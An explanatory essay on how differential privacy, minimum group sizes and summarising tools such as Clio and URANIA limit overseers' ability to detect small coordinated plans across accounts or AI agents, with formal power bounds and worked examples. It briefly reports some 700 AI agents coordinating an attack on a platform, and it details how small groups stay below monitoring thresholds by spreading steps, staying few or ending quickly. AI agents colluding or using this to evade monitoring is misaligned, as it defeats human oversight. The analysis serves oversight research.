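# Why differential privacy and aggregate-only monitoring hide coordinated AI plans

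## What overseers see, and what a coordinated plan leaves in the data

Companies that run AI systems keep records of use, grouped by account. Each record covers one event, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a single action by a software agent. Many of the people who oversee these systems, including safety staff, outside researchers and regulators, never read the records. They often work from totals, short descriptions of groups of similar conversations, or statistics with random error added to hide any single user's data. Differential privacy (DP) is the standard way to decide how much error to add. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the odds of any published result.

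Aggregates work well for questions about crowds, such as how many people ask a chatbot for tax advice or whether coding requests grew after a new release. A coordinated plan is harder to detect because its steps serve one goal but run through several accounts, agents or sectors of the economy, and each step looks ordinary on its own. One actor may hold many accounts, and agents can coordinate among themselves, as about 700 of OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Whether an overseer could find a much smaller and quieter plan depends on which data the overseer can access and what counts as finding it.

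### Why the view is aggregate

Overseers rely on aggregates partly because of volume and privacy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named both as obstacles when it introduced its summarising tool Clio, saying that the scale and diversity of use make comprehensive safety monitoring very difficult. Aggregates seem to address both problems, and their builders expect them to help with oversight. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Google Research system for summarising chatbot conversations under differential privacy, suggests that such information could help providers detect use that violates their safety policies.

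The law also discourages sharing detailed records. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board of European data protection authorities, set out three tests for it. The data must not contain a combination of values unique to one individual, allow linkage with information about the same person from elsewhere, or support a specific, meaningful inference about an individual. Data that passes all three tests is safely anonymous, while data that fails one needs further analysis and may still be anonymous. An investigator who suspects a plan across several sectors wants to perform the linkage that the second test rules out. The board also warns that re-identification succeeds more often against record-level data with many detailed attributes, which gives anyone who shares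 data a reason to share totals. The original records usually still exist, though, and a company that keeps them after anonymising data for a recipient must go on treating them as personal data.

Regulators often receive summaries too. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable AI models, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents separately, within 15 days of discovery, according to the code section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. Each report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and a note on whether internal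 use was involved. From January 2027, the Office must turn these reports into an annual document of "anonymized and aggregated information" for the Legislature and the Governor. The Office itself sees individual incidents, but the duty to report begins at discovery, so it does not receive reports of a plan that the developer never recognised.

### Two worlds with the same totals

Suppose there are 1,000,000 accounts and three sectors, A, B and C, each with one routine step. The step might be requesting a draft supplier enquiry in A, booking freight in B and setting up a payment page in C. In the ordinary world, 10,000 accounts perform A's step during one month, 10,000 perform B's and 10,000 perform C's, each once. The steps are independent, so knowing that an account booked freight does not change the odds that it also set up a payment page.

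In the alternative world the totals are the same, but ten of the accounts perform all three steps as parts of one plan. These ten are included in the 10,000 for each of A, B and C, and the other 9,990 accounts in each total are unconnected. Each of the thirty requests from the ten accounts reads like anyone else's.

The set-up favours the planners. A cruder scheme that pushed one sector far above its usual level would show up in that sector's total, and a scheme that included an unusual request would stand out by its content. An account in the ordinary world can also perform all three steps by chance, so the combination alone doesn't prove anything, and an overseer has to distinguish a common purpose from coincidence.

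### Four levels of access

| Level of access | What the overseer holds | What that is in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy totals | Counts with random error added | Three numbers close to 10,000 |
| Exact totals | True counts, or summaries of groups with their true sizes | 10,000 three times, in both worlds |
| Unlinked records | Each account's own events, with nothing that ties one account to another or to other providers' data | Separate account histories |
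| Linked records | Events joined across accounts or providers through a shared key or other evidence | The ten histories as one case, if the joining evidence exists |

Even the provider can be limited to seeing noisy totals. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system meant to show the service provider only aggregated output with a formal guarantee such as DP. This kind of analysis can still be detailed. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations about image generation into roughly 800 clusters and compared the clusters on 21 features of use without reading any prompts.

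A pilot programme at Anthropic comes close to the second level. In the pilot, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and the researchers received the resulting categories with the percentage of conversations in each. The percentages have sampling error but no added noise. Each study drew its own random sample from its own time window. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes this as a protection because it makes combining studies a poor way to re-identify anyone. Separate samples would also stop a researcher from following a group of accounts from one study to the next.

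An overseer who sees only totals, and not the records behind them, has to trust the category labels as well as the numbers. The partners in the pilot could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compare the answers with the text. They could not make this comparison on Claude data, where some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories. Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the underlying conversations.

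Unlinked records show everything one account did with one provider. If one provider serves sectors A, B and C under the same account, each planner's three steps appear together in one history. If a different provider serves each sector, each provider holds only one of the three steps. An actor with thirty accounts can also use a separate account for every step, so that no history contains more than one. Linked records solve this problem when the accounts share an identifier, such as a payment card, or when other evidence connects them, such as messages that agents sent to one another.

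### Noticing, locating, naming, reconstructing

"Detection" covers four tasks, and they ask for different things from the data.

Noticing a plan means deciding whether one exists at all, which in the example means deciding which of the two worlds produced the month's data. A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it fires when no plan exists, and its power is the probability that it fires when one does. A test has to be judged on both, because one that always fires has a power of 1 but also a false-alarm rate of 1.

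An overseer who has noticed something may still not know where it is. Locating it means identifying the sectors, weeks and kinds of step involved. Naming the participants means listing the ten accounts, though this may not identify the people, since one person may control several accounts. Reconstructing the steps means finding out who did what, in what order, and what passed from one step to the next. Investigators need not do these tasks in this order, since an outside tip can name a participant before any statistic has changed.

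The tasks also differ in the harm a mistake does. A false alarm at the first task, noticing, leads staff to investigate needlessly, while a wrong entry on a list of participants implicates an innocent account holder. This difference is a fair argument for keeping the third task out of routine analytics, and providers do so. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes a tool whose insights are limited to broad patterns and exclude analysis of any specific individual's or customer's behaviour. Noticing requires only one answer about a whole population, so a privacy rule might in principle permit it while forbidding names.

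### What differential privacy guarantees

DP applies to a procedure, called a mechanism, that takes in a dataset and gives out a randomised result. Two datasets are neighbouring if adding or removing one unit of data turns one into the other. A mechanism $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for all neighbouring datasets $x$ and $x'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

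Under differential privacy, any result would have almost the same probability if any one unit were removed from the data. Epsilon limits the factor by which that probability can change. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including one unit can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, and at $\varepsilon = 1$, at most about 2.7 times as likely. Delta allows a small additional difference in probability beyond that factor. Tucker-Ray and colleagues report the stricter form, in which $\delta = 0$ and only the epsilon limit applies, with a total epsilon of at most 0.04.

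Desfontaines's PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* translates epsilon into what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker knows every record except the target's and thinks it 50 per cent likely that the target is in the data. With $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, about 1.1, no output can raise that belief above 75 per cent. The thesis also explains why epsilon cannot be zero in a useful system, which means that such a system must leak some information about individuals. At zero, datasets that differ by one unit would give identical results. Any dataset can be turned into any other by adding and removing units one at a time, so all datasets would give identical results and nobody would learn anything.

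The usual mechanism for a count of individuals adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. Its density at $z$ is $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. If the true count is $n$, the probability density of publishing $y$ depends on the distance $|y-n|$. Adding one individual raises the true count to $n+1$, which changes the distance by at most 1 and therefore the density by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This bound is the differential privacy guarantee. The standard deviation of the noise is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ whether the true count is 12 or 10,000, so DP statistics about large groups remain useful.

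The strength of the protection depends on what counts as one unit. Desfontaines gives the example of a feedback form that each customer may use up to five times. Noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ on the number of suggestions protects one suggestion at level $\varepsilon$, but protecting a customer at that level takes five times as much noise. Liu and colleagues treat one conversation as the unit, as do Tucker-Ray and colleagues. A person with many conversations therefore has weaker protection than the stated $\varepsilon$. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that such a user can affect both how clusters form and several of the statistics computed afterwards.

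The choice of unit also affects how much noise the example needs. Suppose a provider publishes the three sector totals, each with noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$. If the unit is one record, each step enters only one total and the whole release satisfies $\varepsilon$-DP. If the unit is one account, an account may appear in all three totals, so the guarantees add up to $3\varepsilon$ and the provider must triple the noise scale to restore $\varepsilon$-DP. Epsilon also adds up across monthly releases, unless the stated guarantee covers only one month. No unit in common use corresponds to an actor with several accounts, let alone to a plan. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little unless it states epsilon and the unit. NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines for evaluating such claims because large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use DP but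 standards are lacking.

### The claim, and three separate causes

Protection built to hide individuals may also hide small groups, and some of this is intended. Apple polls users' devices for fragments of the prompts they typed, and the devices answer with some randomness. Apple says this method guarantees that "unique or rare prompts aren't discovered". Hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can see it. The appendix to Anthropic's pilot lists "small-group disclosure" among the harms to prevent and gives the members of one recognizable local congregation as its example. A rule that hides a congregation because it is small also hides ten accounts with a common plan.

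DP's guarantee is for one unit. Ten units are ten steps along the chain of neighbouring datasets, and the permitted difference grows with every step, so DP does not by definition make a plan of ten invisible. How much of the protection remains for ten units can be calculated. Apple's case also concerns rare content, whereas the ten accounts in the example do nothing rare in any one sector.

Noise is only one of three causes. The second is a minimum group size, a rule that withholds any group with fewer than a set number of accounts or records. This rule can be used without noise, as in Anthropic's pilot, or in addition to it. Tucker-Ray and colleagues excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations from results that were already differentially private.

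The third cause is the missing link between records. In *SHIP*, a study of how to extract more detailed insights from text under DP, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from the first cause, loss through noise and thresholds. They observe that selecting categories under DP can miss infrequent ones, and that separate counts for each attribute would still fail to preserve how the attributes occur together. A larger epsilon helps with the first problem but not the second, because a list of separate counts has no entry for accounts that appear in more than one of them. In the example, the three sector totals are exactly 10,000 in both worlds before anyone adds noise or withholds a group.

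## How privacy noise limits the detection of a small group

The three sector totals hide the plan even without noise, so the effect of noise shows only in a statistic that would otherwise reveal the plan. If a single provider serves all three sectors under the same accounts, one such statistic is the number of accounts that performed all three steps during the month. In the ordinary world, each account has a 1 per cent chance of performing each step, so about one account in the million performs all three by coincidence. The plan adds ten more. Chance alone produces a count of six or more in fewer than one month in 1,000, while the count in the alternative world is always at least ten. An overseer who saw the exact count would hardly ever miss the plan or raise a false alarm.

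If the provider releases the count only under differential privacy, the overseer's chance of detecting the plan depends on epsilon and on how many units of data the plan involves.

### When one record decides the answer

Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, begin with a single record. Take two datasets, $x$ and $y$, that differ in one record, and a yes/no question whose right answer is no for $x$ and yes for $y$. Any $\varepsilon$-DP test of that question gives the wrong answer on at least one of the two datasets with probability at least

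$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

To prove this, let $p$ be the probability that the test wrongly returns yes on $x$, and $q$ the probability that it wrongly returns no on $y$. The test then returns yes on $y$ with probability $1-q$. Under DP this is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability of a yes on $x$, so $1-q \le e^{\varepsilon}p$. If $p$ and $q$ were both below $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the left side would be above $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the right side below it, so at least one of the two error probabilities must be $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ or more.

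At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the minimum error is 0.475, close to the 0.5 of a coin toss. Asif and colleagues conclude that DP is "inherently incapable" of identifying anomalies both accurately and privately. That is fair when $\varepsilon$ is small, but the minimum error falls quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows, to 0.27 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.018 at $\varepsilon = 4$.

In their experiments, they called a record anomalous if few other records lay close to it, and they built the DP test with the lowest possible error for deciding whether a record was anomalous. They ran it at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on one synthetic dataset and four real ones, covering card fraud, truck failures, mammography and thyroid disease. On randomly drawn records, most of them anomalous, the average error was about 0.475 every time, almost exactly at the limit, even for the card-fraud data with its 284,807 records. On normal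 records, the error was very small in the larger datasets.

Anomalies with exact duplicates elsewhere in the data were also easier to identify, because several records would have to change before the right answer changed. The ten accounts in the example are in a similar position.

### From one record to ten accounts

Removing the ten planners' accounts takes ten steps between neighbouring datasets, so it can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{10\varepsilon}$. This weaker guarantee is called group privacy. For any $k$ units, the proof above still works with $k\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, and the minimum error falls to $1/(1+e^{k\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the minimum error is 0.475 for one account and 0.27 for ten.

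As the ten accounts are removed one at a time, the right answer to "is there a plan?" must change from yes to no at some step, and the single-record limit applies in full at that step. No DP test with a small epsilon can reliably tell nine accounts from ten, but an overseer who only wants to tell ten accounts from none doesn't need that precision.

The minimum error also lumps together two mistakes that matter differently. Most months contain no plan, so an overseer who checks every month needs a low false-alarm rate and then wants as much power as possible. Let $a$ be the false-alarm rate. With the plan in the data, the test can fire with probability at most $e^{k\varepsilon}a$. The guarantee also covers the event that the test stays silent, which gives $1-a \le e^{k\varepsilon}(1-\text{power})$. Together,

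$$\text{power} \le \min\left(a\,e^{k\varepsilon},\; 1-(1-a)\,e^{-k\varepsilon}\right).$$

Wasserman and Zhou proved the first of these limits for one record in *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008). Kifer, Abowd and colleagues give both limits in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper mainly from the US Census Bureau. Further analysis of a DP result can't overcome these limits, because anything computed from that result is also DP. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* calls this property post-processing.

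For the ten accounts and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, the power is at most 0.0027 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $k\varepsilon = 1$, so the test would miss the plan at least 997 times in 1,000. The limit rises to 0.15 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $k\varepsilon = 5$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 0.99995, which is practically no restriction. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) derives a tighter limit for groups, which lowers the last figure to about 0.99 and leaves the other two unchanged.

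Tolerating more false alarms helps only a little. Kifer and colleagues tabulate the limit for one record at $\varepsilon = 1$, and the same figures apply to ten accounts at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A test that raises a false alarm in one ordinary month out of ten would catch the plan at most 27 per cent of the time.

A test with limited power can still occasionally produce strong evidence. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a single output can multiply the odds that the plan exists by up to 148. This could raise an overseer's estimate of the plan's probability from 10 per cent to 94 per cent. A starting estimate of 1 in 1,000 is more realistic for a routine check, and it could rise to at most 13 per cent.

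### How large epsilon has to be

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum epsilon that a test needs. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) does this for a single unit and finds that epsilon must be at least $\ln(\text{power}/a)$. For a group of $k$ accounts, $k\varepsilon$ must be at least that value, which is close to $\ln(1/a)$ when the desired power is high. At $a = 0.001$, $\ln(1/a)$ is about 6.9, so detecting a group of ten accounts requires an epsilon of at least about 0.7. A provider that uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ therefore hides groups of up to roughly 69 accounts from this kind of test, and one that uses $\varepsilon = 1$ hides groups of up to about seven.

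Detection becomes possible at $k\varepsilon = 6.9$ but isn't guaranteed. In the best case, the provider uses its whole epsilon on the one count the plan changes, and the overseer knows what that count would have been without the plan. Laplace noise then achieves the tighter limit almost exactly, and the power at 6.9 is about 0.75. Real overseers are worse off in several ways.

A provider usually publishes many statistics and splits epsilon among them. If it divides $\varepsilon = 1$ equally over twenty statistics and only one reflects the plan, that statistic gets an epsilon of 0.05. For ten accounts, $k\varepsilon$ is then 0.5, and the power is at most 0.0016. Kifer and colleagues make the same point to defend large epsilons. Their table shows a power of up to 0.55 against one person at $\varepsilon = 4$ and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, but only if the release uses its whole epsilon to expose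 that person.

The overseer may also not know which cluster to check. To test the counts for all 800 or so of Tucker-Ray and colleagues' clusters with an overall false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the overseer must limit each test's rate to about one in 800,000. The natural logarithm of 800,000 is 13.6, compared with 6.9 for 1,000, so a group confined to one cluster needs roughly twice the $k\varepsilon$ to be detected as it would if the overseer knew which cluster to check.

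*Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) warns that comparing a noisy statistic with the usual reference tables can push the false-alarm rate far above its nominal level, so the analyst has to work out how the statistic behaves with the noise included. Ordinary users' data also vary, and the overseer rarely knows them. Kifer and colleagues prove for a single record that the limit on power stays the same when everyone else's data are random. The same is true for ten accounts, because an inequality that holds for every possible version of the other records also holds on average. Uncertainty about ordinary users can therefore lower the power but never raise it above the limit.

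The planners can respond by spreading the thirty steps over thirty accounts. This raises $k$ to 30 and loosens the limit. But no account performs all three steps any more, so the three-step count loses its signal, and a larger epsilon won't restore it.

### What counts as one unit

So far, the protected unit has been an account, but many systems, including Google's URANIA, protect single conversations instead. If each of the ten accounts holds twenty conversations, the plan covers 200 units, and the limit on detecting it almost disappears. The table gives the highest possible detection power at a false-alarm rate of 0.001.

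| Epsilon | Account-level DP: 10 units | Conversation-level DP, three conversations per account: 30 units | Conversation-level DP, twenty conversations per account: 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0013 | 0.0074 |
| 0.04 | 0.0015 | 0.0033 | nearly 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.020 | nearly 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

The row for 0.04 corresponds to the total epsilon that Tucker-Ray and colleagues report, with the conversation as the unit of privacy. The guarantee is very strict for one conversation but rules out very little for ten heavy users together.

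An overseer can use this slack only with a statistic that all 200 conversations affect, such as a count of conversations on one topic if the planners had all 200 on that topic. The three-step count would not work, because it rises by ten whether each account has three conversations or twenty. Removing one conversation changes it by at most one, so it needs the same noise under either privacy unit, and at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ its power stays at about 0.0027. The table therefore shows how much detection the guarantee allows, which can be far more than any published statistic achieves.

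Treating the account as the unit of privacy is safer for users. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, recommends user-level protection as the default, according to Captain Compliance's summary, *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*. This default helps both heavy users and planners, because all of an account's conversations then count as one unit.

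Detection would be even harder if the privacy unit were the person rather than the account. Suppose one person controls all ten accounts and the provider knows it. A guarantee for each person would then cover the whole plan, and even at $\varepsilon = 1$ the power would be at most 0.0027. Providers that can't tell which accounts belong together can't offer this guarantee, so DP protects such a person less than an ordinary user with one account.

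The looser $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee adds a further term to the limit. Vadhan's *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) gives this term as $k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta$ for $k$ units. With $\delta = 10^{-6}$, ten accounts and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it adds about 0.0015 to a limit of 0.15. A delta of $10^{-4}$ would add 0.15 and double the limit.

### Repeated releases

A plan that lasts for months appears in many releases. The epsilons of those releases add up, even when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

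Suppose a provider publishes the three-step count every week, the ten accounts repeat their steps each time, and each account has an epsilon of 0.1 that resets weekly. Each week adds 1 to $k\varepsilon$. After six weeks the power can be as high as 0.40, and after seven weeks there is practically no limit on it. Over a year each account accumulates an epsilon of 5.2, although the provider never exceeds its weekly figure. If the 0.1 covered the whole year instead, $k\varepsilon$ would still be 1 at the end of the year and the power would be at most 0.0027.

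Adding epsilons gives a worst-case bound. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* allows a more realistic calculation for noise drawn from a normal distribution. It measures privacy by $\mu$, which for a count is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a group of $k$ accounts, $\mu$ grows to $k\mu$, but over $T$ equally noisy releases it grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. With a weekly $\mu$ of 0.1 and ten accounts, a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 has a power of at most 0.018 after one week, 0.14 after four, 0.53 after ten and 0.82 after sixteen. By the end of the year, the limit is almost 1. If the provider instead fixes $\mu$ at 0.1 for the whole year, the limit is still 0.018 after all 52 releases.

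Averaging the weekly counts can reveal the plan because each week's noise is independent and averages out, while the plan raises the count every week. Switching to ten new accounts each Monday wouldn't help the planners, since the new accounts would raise that week's count as much as the old ones did. A plan that ends within a week is harder to detect because it affects only one noisy count, and later releases add no information about it.

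*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) finds a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ rather than $k$, but for a different kind of group. It studies services in which a chatbot retrieves documents from a private collection and accounts are cheap to open. When $k$ accounts pool their answers, the combined leakage about one document grows with $\sqrt{k}$, so ten accounts with an epsilon of 1 each together learn as much as one account with an epsilon of about 3.16. The square root applies because these accounts query the data from outside and every answer has its own noise. The planners' accounts are inside the data, where a single draw of noise has to cover all ten, so the factor for them is ten.

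### Does DP hide plans?

DP limits what anyone can learn from a few units of data, whether or not those units have a common purpose, so the claim that it hides coordinated plans is too broad. It would hide five hobbyists with an unusual combination of interests just as well as five planners. A plan with 500 accounts would raise the three-step count by 500, which would be obvious against noise with a standard deviation of 14 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

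For common activities, the noise barely affects detection, even when the group is small. If each of a million accounts has a 1 per cent chance of booking freight in a given month, the monthly total varies by about 100 either way through chance. Adding noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ leaves the variation at about 100. A test on the exact total with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would detect ten extra bookings with a probability of 0.0014, and the noise leaves that figure unchanged to four decimal places. With or without the noise, about 310 extra accounts would have to book freight before the overseer had an even chance of detecting them. The noise exceeds the ordinary variation only when $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.014.

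Noise therefore harms detection mainly for rare combinations, where ordinary use is close to zero and an exact count would have been decisive. For example, the exact three-step count would expose the plan almost every time, but with noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the overseer has a 0.27 per cent chance of detecting it.

Researchers who use private statistics can often compensate for noise by collecting more data. According to *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing*, the amount needed to detect a given effect often grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. *The Test of Tests* (2023) splits the data into parts and runs an ordinary test on each. To compare three groups with large differences between them at 95 per cent power, its best version needs 3.6 times as much data as a test without privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 41 times as much at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A provider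 with millions of users can tolerate these increases if it wants to know whether, say, three countries use its chatbot differently. But collecting data from more ordinary users doesn't help it detect a plan with ten participants, because the number of participants stays the same.

A DP label also doesn't show that a release could hide ten people. For the redistricting data from the 2020 US census, Kifer and colleagues estimate that the best test for a change in one person's record could reach a power of 0.49 at a false-alarm rate of 0.01. That test uses all the noisy statistics together and assumes knowledge of everyone else's answers. Under the group rule for Gaussian noise, the limit on power for ten people's records is practically 1. An actual investigator would do much worse, but because they don't know everyone else's answers, not because of the privacy guarantee.

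### The defence of hiding small groups

Defenders of DP reply that the guarantee is working as intended. Kifer and colleagues separate what a dataset teaches about people in general from what it reveals because a particular person is in it. Their example is a large American study, begun in 1952, that established the link between smoking and lung cancer. Anyone can now infer that a young chain smoker has a raised risk. The smoker may not like that, but the study can't have breached the privacy of someone who was never in it. DP should leave such general lessons intact and block inferences that depend on one person's record. What an overseer would learn about the ten accounts depends entirely on their own records, so on this view the overseer has no more right than any other reader to learn it from published statistics.

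Statisticians value the same property for a different reason. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) connects DP with robust statistics, the study of methods that a few bad records can't upset. Its private tests keep nearly the same false-alarm rate and power when a small share of the data is contaminated. For someone estimating a trend, ten strange accounts are contamination, and a good method keeps them from affecting the result. The noise also protects users. Apple collects its noisy statistics from people who opt in, and it promises them that nobody can link specific prompts to individual users. A provider that made such a promise and then quietly weakened the noise to catch planners would break its word to everyone else.

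The reply is convincing for a single person but weaker for a group. Under DP, the privacy bound for a group of ten is ten times the individual $\varepsilon$. Providers choose $\varepsilon$ to suit individuals and the accuracy of their statistics, without deciding what size of group deserves protection, so whether the noise hides a plan by a group of ten is a side effect of that choice. The provider that hides 69 accounts at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ hides seven at $\varepsilon = 1$.

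Researchers also disagree about whether a provider should make such decisions at all. Kifer and colleagues treat every inference about a person as potentially sensitive, partly so that people can later change their minds about what to keep private. Asif and colleagues think that protecting everyone equally reduces accuracy too much when the purpose is to find fraud or disease. They propose "sensitive privacy", which protects normal records fully and anomalous ones less. Their proposal wouldn't obviously expose the ten accounts, because each step those accounts take is normal on its own. It would expose them only if the provider's definition of an anomaly included the combination of steps.

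## How minimum group sizes and summaries remove small patterns

Noise makes a published count less certain, but a minimum group size removes the counts for small groups altogether, so the reader can't tell a withheld group from one that never existed. With chatbot data, a system has to sort free text into groups before it can count anything. Anthropic's Clio and Google's URANIA both do this. Clio relies on minimum group sizes without noise, while URANIA combines a minimum size with differential privacy.

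### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts with a sample of conversations and records several attributes of each, called facets (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A short program can compute simple facets, such as the number of turns. A language model extracts the others, such as the topic or the task the user wanted done, and writes a brief summary.

Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that places $k$ centres among them, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps. Staff choose $k$ to suit the dataset, and it can be in the many thousands. A language model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description for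 it. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top and thousands of narrow ones at the bottom.

Clio has four privacy layers that limit what an analyst can see. It instructs the model that summarises conversations to leave out private information. It then discards every cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes the remaining clusters gets the same instruction, and a last model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to cover details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

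Clio's developers also tested whether it could recover a known set of topics. They generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 broad categories. Clio placed 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, the figure was 84 per cent. These are good results for large groups, but the 20 categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, so Clio could misplace every conversation from a group of ten and still score 94 per cent.

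In a manual check of 200 real conversations, 96 per cent of the summaries were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Such a summary would tend to omit a step in a plan that looks ordinary.

Clio finds patterns only across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues call it "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". They add that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent, and that it may miss misuse that someone spreads subtly over requests to different models.

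These figures describe Clio in December 2024, when it ran on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tamkin and colleagues planned to move it to newer models, which should make fewer mistakes in summaries but wouldn't restore clusters that the size rule discards. Anthropic's 2026 pilot later gave outside researchers access to data on Claude's use, but it kept a minimum group size.

### Clio's safety runs

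Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse. For these runs, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit of descriptions. Staff can trace the results back to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised people may see them.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of coordinated abuse:

- Many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation of the accounts showed that they were working together.
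- Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed them for coordinated violations.
- Heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people who were reselling access to Claude.

The keyword case is especially relevant because only the overall pattern was unacceptable, not any single conversation. But none of the three cases is evidence that aggregate-only access can expose a coordinated plan, because each time authorised staff went from a suspicious cluster to the accounts and conversations behind it. A reader with only the keyword cluster's title and size would have seen strong demand for search-engine keywords, which has many innocent explanations. The resellers might not have appeared under the normal settings, since "several accounts" may be too few to pass the minimum.

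All three operations were also repetitive. They sent many requests on one topic, reused one prompt structure, or sent a large volume of traffic from a few accounts. Clustering is best at detecting repetition. The ten accounts in the example, by contrast, divide their work into three different steps and perform each step once.

### How URANIA adds a formal guarantee

Clio's privacy depends partly on language models following instructions, so nobody can state its strength as an epsilon. Liu and colleagues designed URANIA to provide a guarantee that holds regardless of how the models behave.

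URANIA also begins with summaries and embeddings, but it finds the cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means. It releases only the centres, because a list of which conversation belongs to which cluster would expose individual records. Internally, it assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold. The evaluation used an epsilon of 1 for this step, at which the noise rarely changes a count by more than two. The threshold therefore has far more effect than the noise on which clusters are skipped. If the threshold were 50, a cluster of ten conversations would pass only if the noise added at least 40, which practically never happens.

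For each cluster that passes, a language model reads a sample of the conversations and picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. URANIA adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones. Another model then writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

This protects users well, but it removes a lot of detail. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether the chatbot speaks Russian. A system without DP labelled the cluster "Russian Language Support and Communication", while URANIA labelled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Even a cluster made up entirely of one plan's conversations could get a label too general to interest an investigator.

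### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues tested URANIA on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with Simple-Clio, their simplified copy of Clio. Simple-Clio has no formal privacy guarantee and averages about 150 conversations per cluster. Topic coverage in the table is the share of Simple-Clio's topics that also appeared in URANIA's results. The total epsilon includes 1 for the size test and 1 for building the keyword list.

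| Setting, as Liu and colleagues label it | Epsilon for clustering | Epsilon for keyword counts | Total epsilon | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | no limit | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

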